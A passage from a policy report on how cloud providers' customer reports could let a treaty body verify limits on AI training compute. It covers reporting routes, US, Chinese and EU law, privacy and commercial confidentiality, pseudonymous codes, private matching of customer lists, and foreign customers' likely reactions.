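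The defence also applies only partly to a treaty body. Much of the value of bank reports comes from looking up people the police already suspect. A treaty body would usually start without a suspect, so the 11.7 percent of cases that began with a filing is the more relevant figure. But unlike the police, it would have a list of declared training runs, and a computer could check every report against that list.

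American investigators have another tool that a treaty body could copy. They can send a suspect's name through FinCEN to thousands of financial institutions, which must say whether they have dealt with that person. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive answers, about nine per subject. In the earlier example of a company that divided its work among four providers, a treaty body that learned of one order could ask all the large cloud companies whether they had the same customer. It would find the other three orders even if no provider had reported them.

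### Through the national authority

A provider in state B could report to B's national authority, which would forward the report to the treaty body, as in the chemical system. B's officials could correct mistakes and remove duplicates, and they would have the legal power to punish a provider that lied.

The provider could still omit a customer, change the figures or report late. The government could then do the same. It might delay the report until a friendly company had finished its run, or delete the line about a large data transfer on the last day. It could also classify the report and send nothing.

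A treaty could make such interference easier to notice. When the provider files its report, it could also send the treaty body a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The treaty body would learn nothing about the customer, but it would know that the report existed and could later check that B had forwarded the original. If the provider numbered its reports consecutively, the treaty body could also tell when one was missing. B could order its providers to stop sending fingerprints, but then several companies would have to break the treaty procedure on its behalf, and the treaty body could easily see that the fingerprints had stopped.

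The signed statements suggested earlier for providers with nothing to report have a precedent. American companies covered by the Additional Protocol have a "No Changes Report", according to OMB.report's *AP-A through AP-Q various site forms*.

It would also help if the national authority did not take orders from ministers. Members of the Egmont Group made the independence of financial intelligence units a core requirement in 2025, according to EAG, the regional anti-money-laundering body for Eurasia. The Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024 2025* (2026) says that the change will need enforcement procedures. A formal rule of independence would do little in a country where the government controls both the authority and the courts.

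A group of states could instead share one authority. The European Atomic Energy Community, for example, is a party to an Additional Protocol alongside several of its members, according to the IAEA's text. A shared authority would make it harder for one government to suppress a report about its own cloud company.

### Directly from the company

Providers could report to the treaty body without going through their governments. None of the three systems works this way for routine reports, though chemical and nuclear inspectors see company records when they visit a site.

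If the provider reported directly to the treaty body, B's government could not edit or delay the report. But the government could forbid the provider to send one, or threaten to withdraw government contracts if the provider reported a favoured customer. The provider would also have its own reason not to report a customer who had just paid it $43 million. The treaty body could not fine the provider, so it would have to ask B to do so under B's law.

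Reports sent directly to an international body might also arrive in inconsistent formats and have to be handled by a small staff. This should be less of a problem for computing than it would be for banking, because a few companies dominate the cloud market. Even in banking, where hundreds of thousands of businesses file some kind of report, ten of them filed about 45 percent of all suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

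A better arrangement would have the provider send the same report to the national authority and the treaty body on the same day. The authority could add corrections but not remove the original. Governments would dislike losing the chance to read the report first, which is probably the main obstacle.

### As findings a government chooses to share

A government could keep the providers' reports and tell the treaty body only what it chose to. This route needs the least new law, so it is the most likely to operate soon.

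FinCEN already publishes selected findings from bank reports. In 2025 it identified about $9 billion in possible 2024 transactions by Iranian shadow-banking networks, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. The analysis is useful, and the banks that filed the reports could not have produced it alone. But FinCEN lists maximum pressure on Iran among the administration's priorities, and nobody outside the government can tell which other countries appear in the database.

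The American advisory on distillation in September 2026 shows the same difficulty with AI. Outsiders could not see the account records behind its accusations or check them for the same mistakes about dates.

Selected findings could still start an inquiry, as a whistleblower's tip could. A treaty body should ask for the original record before relying on a finding, and it could never treat the absence of findings as reassurance.

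| Route | What the company can do | What its government can do | What the treaty body would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the national authority | Omit, falsify or delay | Suppress, alter or delay | Missing or altered reports, if it receives fingerprints |
| Directly from the company | Omit, falsify or delay | Forbid a report or press the company to change it | A company that stops reporting |
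| Selected findings | Mislead its government | Choose what to share, how to present it and when | Almost nothing |

The treaty body's staff or governing board could also delay a report on any of these routes, particularly if a powerful member objected. Automatic deadlines for asking a state to explain would make such a delay harder to hide.

### Why a government might keep the reports as intelligence

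American providers' customer records would mostly give a treaty body information about other countries. The 2024 proposal required reports only on foreigners, and the November 2026 rule is meant to identify companies from China and other restricted countries. Even if the United States forwarded everything it collected under such rules, the treaty body might receive detailed reports on Chinese companies using American data centres but nothing about an American company training a larger model.

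One-sided reporting has precedents in nuclear agreements. Under its protocol (UK government, 2024), the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, reports research and other activities that involve or are relevant to states without them. India's protocol concentrates on exports (IAEA, 2014). These arrangements fit a system in which some states have nuclear weapons and others have promised not to acquire them. An AI treaty that bound the United States and China equally would have no such division, and China would have little reason to accept reports that covered only its own companies.

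The United States might not want to share the reports either. If the treaty body asked a Chinese developer about its rented chips, the developer would know that its provider had reported it, and could start renting in a country with no reporting rule. American intelligence officials might prefer to keep watching the developer. They could also save the information for a negotiation, or withhold it because it would embarrass an American cloud company.

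The US government has some reasons to share customer records with an international body. A warning from that body may be more persuasive than an accusation from Washington. Customer records are also easier to share than most intelligence, because a provider's bill reveals less about American intelligence methods than an intercepted message would. But a government that can decide case by case will tend to share the records that help it.

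The treaty would therefore have to limit that choice. If every provider reported every customer above the threshold, including domestic ones, and sent a copy directly to the treaty body, the United States could still use the reports as intelligence but would no longer be the only one to have them.

### What Chinese providers know about their customers

Chinese law already requires many online companies to identify their users. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, companies that provide internet access, domain names, phone connections, messaging or publishing services must obtain a user's real identity and refuse service to anyone who does not give it. The Counter-Terrorism Law, in force since 2016, requires telecommunications and internet businesses to check their customers' identities and turn away those who refuse. Neither law mentions rented computing, but the wording of the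 Counter-Terrorism Law is broad enough to cover cloud companies.

The rules for AI services are less uniform. China's 2023 regulation on "deep synthesis", which covers software that generates text, images, sound or video, requires providers to verify users' identities through a mobile number, an identity card number, an organisation's registration code or a national online identity service. Unverified users may not publish content through the service. A draft of China's separate rules on generative AI, issued in April 2023, would also have required real identities. The final rules, which took effect that August, dropped this express requirement, but providers must sign agreements with registered users. The final rules do not apply to a company that offers no service to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover an API sold only to foreign businesses.

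The organisation's registration code would be particularly useful to a treaty body. Every Chinese company has one, so a report could identify the customer by number instead of by a translated name. However, the number would not reveal the customer's parent company.

These rules are meant to help the Chinese authorities find the person behind an account. They do not require providers to report routinely when a customer uses a large amount of computing to train a model, or to send anything to an international body. China would need a new reporting duty to make a treaty declaration, as the United States would. Identity checks would probably be easier to introduce in China, since providers there already make many of them. But outsiders would have more trouble trusting the results, because the Chinese government has strong influence over the companies and the courts.

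### Could the United States and China report to each other?

Both countries already accept reciprocal duties over civilian industry. As members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, they declare their chemical plants and admit OPCW inspectors. The difficulty with AI would be what each government had to reveal.

If each side reported only foreign customers, the exchange would be unequal. Chinese developers have sought American chips and models because they are scarce at home, while American developers have much less reason to rent computers in China. American providers might report dozens of Chinese customers for every American customer in a Chinese data centre. Chinese providers would be legally required to report but would have few customers to report, and American officials might well object that they were getting too little in return.

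Reporting all large customers, whatever their nationality, would be fairer and would better suit a limit on training. The United States and China would each disclose orders by their own AI companies. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule provides for this, and Chinese officials may regard a list of their country's largest training runs as a state secret. Companies that train on their own computers would still have to declare that use separately.

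Mutual reporting therefore looks unlikely before the two governments agree on a limit they both want to check, and the dialogue they announced in September 2026 is far from such an agreement. They could begin with a smaller step modelled on the importer's confirmation in the Additional Protocol. One government would give the other a company's registration number and the dates of a large order, and the other would have 60 days to say whether it recognised the order.

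## What would reporting cost in user privacy and commercial confidentiality?

Reports on large orders for chips would reveal little personal information, because the customers are companies and a registration number is enough to identify them. Identity checks on ordinary users of model APIs would reveal far more. Reports on large orders are more sensitive commercially, because a rival could estimate from a single report how big a model a developer is training and when it might be ready.

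### Collecting identity documents

In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers had compromised a customer-support contractor and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. The attackers claimed to have taken many more, which Discord disputed. Identity documents show dates of birth and faces, which users can't replace after a theft as they could a payment card.

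Civil-liberties groups had warned of such thefts in comments on the 2024 proposal. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) argued that storing customer records for two years would make cloud providers an attractive target for some of the attackers the rule was meant to stop. The Global Network Initiative (GNI 2024), a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, added that governments would order providers to hand the records over. ITIF, a technology think tank, also warned of new privacy risks in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), although it was at least as worried about American competitiveness.

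CDT thought Americans would lose privacy too. Providers would have to check anyone who claimed to be American, and a driving licence wouldn't prove that they were, because foreign visitors can get one. CDT expected providers to ask for passports, green cards or birth certificates and to keep copies for auditors. It was particularly concerned about journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad. CDT probably overestimated how often the rule would have required a passport, since the draft also treated anyone located in the United States as a US person.

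CDT asked the department to make providers destroy the documents promptly after checking them. A provider could keep a note of what it had seen and when, and an auditor could test the procedure on a sample of customers. To check a company renting 10,000 chips, the provider could mostly use the public company register and would need few personal documents.

The problem is harder for model APIs, because a provider looking for distillers can't collect data only on suspects. Reserving full checks for organisations and heavy users, as suggested earlier, would at least spare most people from handing over documents.

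### Joining a name to its use

A stolen customer list shows who pays for computing. If it also links each name to the questions that person sent to a model, the thief may learn about an illness, a planned divorce or an unpublished news story. Account data can reveal a lot even without the questions themselves. The 2024 draft would have required providers to record the IP address, date and time of every access by a foreign customer. For an individual, those records would show roughly where and when they worked.

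Linking accounts to people also creates a risk of false accusation. Anthropic traced some of the accounts in the DeepSeek campaign to particular researchers. If a provider linked an account to the wrong employee and named them in a report, that person could end up in a dispute between two governments with no practical way to correct the record.

Providers can reduce this risk by storing identities separately from usage records, linking the two only when an account passes a threshold or is flagged, and logging each time staff link them. The report can name the company but not its employees.

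Heim and colleagues class the records needed to oversee rented computers as non-confidential, which is a good answer to the privacy objection for those computers. It doesn't resolve the objection for APIs, because a provider looking for distillation has to analyse the questions users send.

### Sending the record abroad

A customer may be willing to give its name to an American provider but not to every government in a treaty body. Suppose an exiled opposition group rents servers from that provider. If an AI treaty copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that lets member states see one another's declarations, and the group's home government were a member, that government could get the group's name from the US declaration.

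A high compute threshold largely removes this danger. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take 320 H100s running all year, which an exile newspaper does not need. But the newspaper might pass a threshold of a billion tokens a year if it translated its whole archive with a model. Reports about API use should therefore stay with the provider or the national authority until there is other evidence of distillation.

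Governments may later use the records for purposes other than treaty verification. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that an earlier export law allowed the Commerce Department to release certain information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies without first deciding that this served the national interest. An AI treaty would need to restrict the use of its reports to checking compliance, and each member state would need to put that restriction into its own law.

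### What American law lets a provider disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public may disclose customer data. Under the text published by FindLaw, a provider may not knowingly give the content it stores or processes for a customer to "any person or entity" unless an exception applies. It may give account data to private parties, but it needs consent, legal process or another exception to give that data to a "governmental entity".

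The training report in the 2024 proposal consisted mainly of account data and was meant for the Commerce Department. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the Stored Communications Act therefore appeared to prohibit the report. Salgado had directed Google's responses to law enforcement, and Litt had been general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence. CDT and GNI made the same objection.

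The department could reply that IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the proposal, expressly lets the president require reports on transactions. Salgado and Litt answer that a general power from the 1970s does not override a later and more specific law, and that Congress could have added an exception for declared emergencies but did not. Their argument seems stronger. They also point out that the department never mentioned the conflict in its explanation of the proposal.

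The government can still get the records one customer at a time. GovInfo's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* shows what each kind of legal process can obtain:

- With a subpoena, the government can obtain a customer's name, address, means of payment, length and type of service, session times and assigned network addresses.
- For other account data, such as detailed records of power use or network traffic, it normally needs a court order. It must offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.
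- For content, it needs a warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer.

CDT thinks access to the IP address records in the 2024 proposal might also require a court order. That would be a serious obstacle for a treaty body, because training a large model is not a crime, so there may be no criminal investigation that the records could be relevant to.

Customer consent could be another legal basis for reporting. CDT says the consent exception did not cover the 2024 reporting duty, but a provider could write consent into its contracts for very large orders. A court might question whether a customer had consented freely if the law required every provider to demand it, though a company placing a $43 million order would at least have lawyers to review the clause.

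The Act defines "governmental entity" as a department or agency of the United States or of a state or local government, according to CustomsMobile. On that wording, an American provider is allowed to send account data to a treaty body but not to the US Commerce Department.

A court might hesitate to read the Act so literally. The Act contains an exception for orders from foreign governments that have an executive agreement with the United States, and that exception would be largely unnecessary for account data if providers could already send it to any foreign government. A literal reading would also let American officials on the treaty body's board see records that they would otherwise need a subpoena to obtain. Congress could settle the question in the law implementing the treaty by authorising the report to both recipients and barring its use for ordinary police work.

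### The same report about a German customer

Suppose the company renting 10,000 H100s is German, the data centre is in Virginia, and the contract is with the provider's Irish subsidiary. The provider prepares the specimen report and adds the names of the customer's owners, a contact person's email address and the IP addresses used.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, including the owners' names, the email address and the IP addresses. It does not generally protect facts about companies, so it mostly does not cover the customer's name, registration number, chips and hours.

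| Part of the record | To the US Commerce Department | To a treaty body, under US law | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name and number | Needs legal process, consent or another exception | Allowed on a literal reading | Generally no |
| Chips, hours and dates | The same | The same | No |
| Owners' names, contact's email, IP addresses | The same | The same | Yes |
| Code, training data, finished model | Stricter legal process, consent or another exception | Needs consent or another exception | Only for information about people |

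Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to disclose personal data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company may still use the regulation's other grounds for sending data abroad, such as an important public interest recognised by EU law or the law of a member state. The GDPR restricts transfers to international organisations as well as to foreign countries.

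An AI treaty that Germany or the EU had joined could therefore provide a legal basis for the report. If only an American regulation required it, the provider would risk a fine whether or not it filed. GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, so a provider with sales of $100 billion would risk up to $4 billion in Europe for filing the report, compared with $86 million in the United States for failing to file it in the earlier example.

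CDT also considers the two-year retention period in the 2024 proposal inconsistent with the GDPR, which often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. The GDPR lets a company process data to meet a legal duty, but only if the duty comes from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American retention rule would not qualify.

Privacy law has already made it harder for investigators to get data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024) records that many commenters wanted American law enforcement to have help getting data held by domain name registries, because this had become harder since the GDPR took effect.

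The simplest solution is to leave people's names out of the international report. The original specimen named no individuals and would still let a treaty body add up a company's orders. The provider could keep the owners' names until they were needed for an inquiry. This would not remove every European objection. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that conflicts with European law. A treaty that included the EU could address both laws.

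### What a rival could learn

Removing the owners' names does nothing for the customer's commercial secrets. The specimen report gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A rival could combine two rules of thumb, that training takes about six operations per token and parameter and that a developer uses about 20 tokens for each parameter:

parameters = √(operations ÷ 120) = √(3.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 120) ≈ 500 billion

The rival would infer that the model has about 500 billion parameters, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and finished its main training on 29 May. Many developers depart from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so the size estimate could be off by a factor of several. The date would be more reliable, and it would help a competitor decide when to launch its own product.

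A complete set of reports would also expose the provider's secrets by showing which large customers it serves, how much capacity they use and which have recently left. A government that owned or favoured a competing cloud company could pass this on, and the competitor would know which customers to approach and when their contracts ended.

A treaty body wants the first report before training starts, when a leak would do the most damage. A report becomes less sensitive once the model is on sale, and companies sometimes announce large cloud contracts themselves. Splitting the report in two, as suggested earlier, would at least keep measured use and data transfers out of the first report.

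The November 2026 export rule may already require a data centre to tell its chip supplier a good deal about its customers, and the supplier may have a commercial interest in that information.

### How far American law protects company submissions

The older export law, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), required the Commerce Department to withhold information about licence applications from "public disclosure" unless the Secretary found release to be in the national interest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has a similar rule. That rule restricts publication, which is different from confidential sharing with an international body, but it does not clearly authorise such sharing either.

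This protection would probably not have covered the 2024 training report, because the report would not have been a licence application and its legal basis was IEEPA. The department could still have refused a public request for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The Trade Secrets Act protects a wider range of business information held by the government. A federal employee who discloses it without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. Officials would therefore want clear permission from Congress before sending a provider's report to a treaty body.

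Congress has written such permissions before, with different limits. According to PolicyRisk's *Exemption From Disclosure*, the government may share confidential filings about certain foreign investments with allied governments for national security purposes, if the Secretary approves. A permission limited to allies would be too narrow for an AI treaty that included China. The rules on American export filings are stricter. According to the list reproduced by CustomsMobile, an exporter may not give a filing to a foreign government, because that counts as a non-official use. A similar rule for training reports would prevent a provider from sending a copy directly to the treaty body.

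The closest precedent is the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. It exempts companies' confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act (GovInfo, *Confidentiality of information*), but the government must provide that information to the treaty's Technical Secretariat and to other member states as the Convention requires (Civic Source, *22 U.S.C. § 6744*). A neighbouring section, quoted by CounselStack, refers to supplying the "minimum amount of information" necessary.

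The chemical law also lets other federal agencies receive the information for law enforcement, and hearings about violations are normally closed, according to CustomsMobile. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Confidential Business Information* lists prices, finances and research as protected, but its protection for sales and marketing data excludes shipment data. Drafters of an AI version would have to decide whether data on chips and hours used is more like shipment data, which a treaty body must see, or like research plans. Such data resembles both, so the law should protect it from publication but require its disclosure to inspectors.

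American criminal law would give a company less protection once the report had left the country. International organisations are usually immune from lawsuits, so a company harmed by a leak might have nobody to sue. The treaty could offer compensation for proven leaks, but a company would find it hard to prove where a rival got its information.

### Replacing names with codes

A pseudonymous identifier is a code that stands for a customer. It lets a treaty body add up orders without learning whose they are. It would work like this:

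1. An issuing office checks a company's registration number and identifies its ultimate parent.
2. It calculates a code from the parent's number and a secret key.
3. The customer gives the code to each provider, which confirms it with the office and puts it in its reports instead of the name.
4. The treaty body adds up all the computing under each code.
5. If a total passes the agreed limit, the office reveals the company behind the code.

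The method needs a secret key because otherwise anyone who knew it could calculate the code for every company in the register and match each code to its company. Even with a key, someone who followed the industry might easily guess which company had a code attached to 10,000 H100s in Virginia from March to May. If the company kept the same code for years, one correct guess would expose all its past orders. Changing the code every year would limit the damage, but the office would then have to connect the old and new codes so that the treaty body could still count use over a rolling year.

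Health researchers link coded records of millions of patients, so the number of cloud customers would not be a problem. But hospitals are not usually trying to hide a patient from the researcher, so this doesn't show that linking would work if a cloud provider were trying to hide a customer. In finance, more than two million companies and other organisations have a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that regulators use to connect transactions. The code could help a treaty body recognise one customer across several providers, but it would not conceal the customer's identity, because the register is public.

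### Proving one fact about a customer

A digital credential could let a customer prove one fact without showing the rest of its documents. Suppose a provider needs to confirm that a company's ultimate parent is not in a restricted country. The company registry issues a digitally signed file containing the company's number, address, owners and parent. The company's software then shows the provider only the parent's country, with proof that the registry signed it. A more advanced method, a zero-knowledge proof, would show only that the country is not on the restricted list.

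The provider still learns which registry issued the credential and whether the answer was yes. Some designs also let two providers recognise the same credential, which weakens privacy but helps in adding up a customer's orders across providers. The answer is only as reliable as the registry's information, so a front company with a clean registered owner would pass.

Several American states issue digital driving licences that let people prove they are over 21 without showing their date of birth. A similar credential for nationality might have helped Anthropic comply with the June 2026 order. No comparable system lets cloud providers worldwide verify who ultimately owns a company.

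Credentials help providers decide whom to serve. They are much less useful for enforcing a limit on training, because a company can prove what country it is from to four providers and still place four orders that together exceed the limit.

### Matching customer lists in private

Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which would deal with the four orders by letting providers find customers they have in common. One version uses two secret mathematical operations that give the same result whichever is applied first.

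Suppose two providers both serve a company whose number they convert to 5. Provider 1 has the secret number 3, and Provider 2 has the secret number 4. Each raises 5 to the power of its own secret number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. They exchange the results and repeat the calculation:

- Provider 1 gets 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. Provider 2 then calculates 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18.
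- Provider 2 gets 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4. Provider 1 then calculates 4³ = 64, which also leaves 18.

Both get 18, so they know they share a customer. A customer on only one list results in a number with no match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards to the secrets.

Each provider still learns which customers it shares with the other and roughly how long the other's list is. A dishonest provider could also add companies it does not serve to its own list to find out whether the other provider serves them. The providers could prevent this by accepting only entries signed by the customer.

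The four providers then need to add up the computing in their orders without showing each other the figures. Say one provider has an order of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Working in units of 10²⁵, it picks a random number, such as 58.2, and sends that to one office and the difference, 3.1 − 58.2 = −55.1, to another. The other three providers do the same with their own random numbers. Each office adds up what it receives, and the two totals add up to 12.4, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Neither office can see any single order unless the two secretly cooperate.

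Google has used private matching with advertisers to measure how much people spent after seeing an advertisement, without exchanging individual purchase records. Estonian researchers used similar methods to link about 10 million tax records with some 600,000 education records. Both projects involved far more records than a list of large cloud customers would contain. However, the organisations wanted the calculation to succeed and nobody was trying to distort the result, whereas a cloud customer evading a treaty could split its purchases between front companies.

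### Reporting only totals

Providers could avoid identifying customers by reporting the total computing used by large customers from each country. The treaty body would compare the total with what that country had declared. Statistical offices have long published business data this way, and they commonly withhold a figure if too few companies contribute to it.

The same precaution would be necessary here. If only one company from a country used a provider, the country's total would be that company's use. If two did, each could subtract its own use from the total to learn the other's. But many countries have few developers able to place such orders, so a rule requiring at least three contributors could remove the countries that a treaty body wanted to check.

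Totals also don't show the size of individual runs. Suppose state A declares 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations by its companies abroad, all in permitted runs, while providers report 3.2 × 10²⁶. The missing 1.2 × 10²⁶ could be one run above the limit of 10²⁶ or twelve legal runs of 10²⁵. The treaty body would know that A had left something out, but not which company or data centre to ask about. Aggregated reports are therefore useful for checking whether national declarations are roughly complete, but they give almost no help in finding a prohibited run.

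### Showing more only when the evidence justifies it

Tiered access would keep the details available without sending all of them to everyone. At the first level, a few analysts could see customers identified only by code, along with their parent companies' countries, the chips and the dates. If the orders under one code passed the limit, named officers at the second level would receive the company's identity and the provider's full report. At the third level, inspectors could examine traffic records at the provider's offices without taking copies.

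Standard nuclear safeguards agreements contain a similar arrangement, under which the IAEA may examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises. Inspectors have worked within such limits for decades, though a system covering tens of thousands of cloud customers might have more sites to inspect.

A request for more detail may also show the provider that officials want to identify the customer behind a code. The provider may then warn the customer, which could move its partly trained model elsewhere. The treaty could forbid such warnings, as American banking rules do for suspicious activity reports. It could also require providers to preserve their records before they learn which code is under investigation.

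### Where secrecy would protect the cheat

A treaty body can't ask state A to explain an order when it knows the customer only by a code. If A's government controls the key that links codes to names, it can protect the company by refusing to reveal the name. If the key is controlled by the government of state B, where the provider is based, B decides when another country's company comes under suspicion. An office that neither government controls should have the power to reveal the name, and it should have to do so automatically once the customer's total passes the limit.

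Codes also hide mistakes. An official who sees the names of two customers might notice that they share an address or a director. With codes, the companies look unrelated, and each may stay below the limit. The treaty body could reveal a random sample of codes to check the ownership records, but sampling would probably miss a small group. If A had 200 reported customers, four of them fronts for one developer, revealing 10 codes would give about a 19 percent chance of selecting at least one front, and officials would still have to recognise it as a front.

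For that reason, the issuing office should see the names, addresses and directors of all reported companies from the start, even if the treaty body's analysts see only codes. The office could then look for connections and give related companies the same code. Because it would hold a complete list of large customers, it would need strict limits on staff access and independent audits. Customers would be better protected if nobody could see the whole list, but a developer could then use front companies with little risk that anyone would connect them.

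## How would foreign customers respond?

Industry groups warned the Commerce Department in 2024 that its rule would drive foreign customers away from American cloud providers. A mass departure looks unlikely, because US providers kept growing in Europe after the surveillance disclosures of 2013, which were a much bigger shock to trust. But a treaty body needs the records of a few developers, and they can move a training run to a non-US provider far more easily than a ministry can move its tax system.

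### What commenters predicted

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, argued that identity checks would push users towards non-American providers. It expected business customers to have the strongest incentive to switch, because they would have to disclose their owners and keep the information up to date. Foreign competitors could also charge less, because they would not have to pay for the checks.

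The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. The department had assumed $39 and 20 minutes. If cloud checks cost as much as the banks' reviews, a customer paying $20 a month would take more than two years to cover a $500 review. A $4,500 review would add about 0.01 percent to the $43 million chip order in the earlier example. The delay would matter more to that customer than the fee, since a developer racing its competitors would not want to wait a month to start a 90-day run.

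ITIF was more concerned about the AI training report. It said foreign customers did not want the US government to know how and why they used cloud services. It compared the report with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad, and said other countries had responded to that law by favouring their own providers.

The similar warning from commenters in 2021 was about the special measures. It is weak evidence of how customers would respond to reporting alone, because losing access to a service is a stronger reason to leave than appearing in a report.

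These predictions are plausible, but they come from reasoning about incentives rather than observing customers. The coalition's members would also have had to pay for the checks.

### What happened after 2013

In June 2013 newspapers revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from American internet companies. Two months later, ITIF (2013) estimated that US cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in revenue by 2016. According to Forrester, the upper estimate assumed that US providers would lose 20 percent of their potential foreign revenue. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss at up to $180 billion, a quarter of IT service providers' revenue, assuming that customers cared more about government spying than about the benefits of the cloud.

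Revenue at Amazon's cloud business instead rose from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Those figures include American customers, but the European figures also show no shift away from US providers. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), European companies' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then stayed there. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold 70 percent of the European market.

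ITIF could still have been right that the disclosures cost US companies money, because it predicted a loss relative to the growth they would otherwise have had. Nobody can observe that growth, but each percentage point of the European market is worth about €610 million a year. If distrust kept the American share five points lower than it would have been, US providers would lose about €3 billion a year while still growing quickly.

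Foreign customers may have accounted for the risk of US government access before the NSA leaks of 2013. An analyst told The Christian Science Monitor that businesses had worried about such access since the Patriot Act of 2001 (*How the NSA leaks could affect the US cloud computing industry*). Price may also have mattered more to customers than privacy. Amazon cut some of its cloud prices by 80 percent in July 2013, a month after the first leaks.

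### Europe wants to depend less on American clouds

Washington could order American providers to stop their service, which gives European governments a new reason to worry about them. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) quotes Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warning that critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off". The Fable 5 suspension in June 2026 showed how quickly this could happen to an AI model.

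US providers have tried to reassure European customers with "sovereign" clouds that keep data in Europe, but they cannot promise that American law will not reach that data. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. A University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that the CLOUD Act covers data in European data centres, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026).

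On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, under which public bodies would choose cloud services according to four levels of sovereignty. Digital Magazin gives the share of government data that the Commission expects at each of the first three levels. The last figure in the table is the remainder after subtracting those three shares from 100%.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
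|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stored in European data centres | 70% |
| 2 | No state outside the EU can switch the service off remotely | 20% |
| 3 | Provider based and controlled in the EU, with European staff | 9% |
| 4 | Further requirements, including on hardware | About 1% |

An American company with data centres in Frankfurt could presumably meet the first level, so most government data could stay where it is. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argues that the draft act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. Most of the critics who call it discriminatory are from outside the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). A draft report by van Lanschot and another member of the European Parliament would make public bodies buy more from European providers, according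 to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. Parliament and the member states must still approve the act.

Some buyers have already turned to European providers. In April 2026 the Commission awarded cloud contracts for its own use to four groups made up mainly of European companies. The research firm Gartner says a fifth of European workloads are shifting to local clouds and expects European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure to triple between 2025 and 2027, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. The shift has not shown up in market share. A European Parliament study cited by Digital Magazin puts European providers' share at 13 percent, slightly below Synergy's figure, although new contracts can take years to affect such totals.

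### Asia and Brazil after the November rule

The November 2026 export rule is a more recent test of how foreigners react to American controls. It both restricts the supply of chips and requires customer checks, and by December it had been in force for only a few weeks.

Governments in the affected countries mostly chose to cooperate. Singapore described itself as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help US officials carry out checks there, and Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply.

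Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the effects of the US restrictions on chip sales. ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complained of unequal competition because American-owned clouds are exempt from the licence requirement, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Officials have not ruled out contesting the rule, but Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported little alarm among them. They acknowledged that the United States largely controls the supply of these chips.

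The exemption could even send some customers to American providers. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said that firms renting from a US cloud would be less affected than those wanting their own chips. He expected new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months. A Brazilian start-up that needs Nvidia chips next month may find it easier to rent them from Amazon than to wait for a local provider to get a licence.

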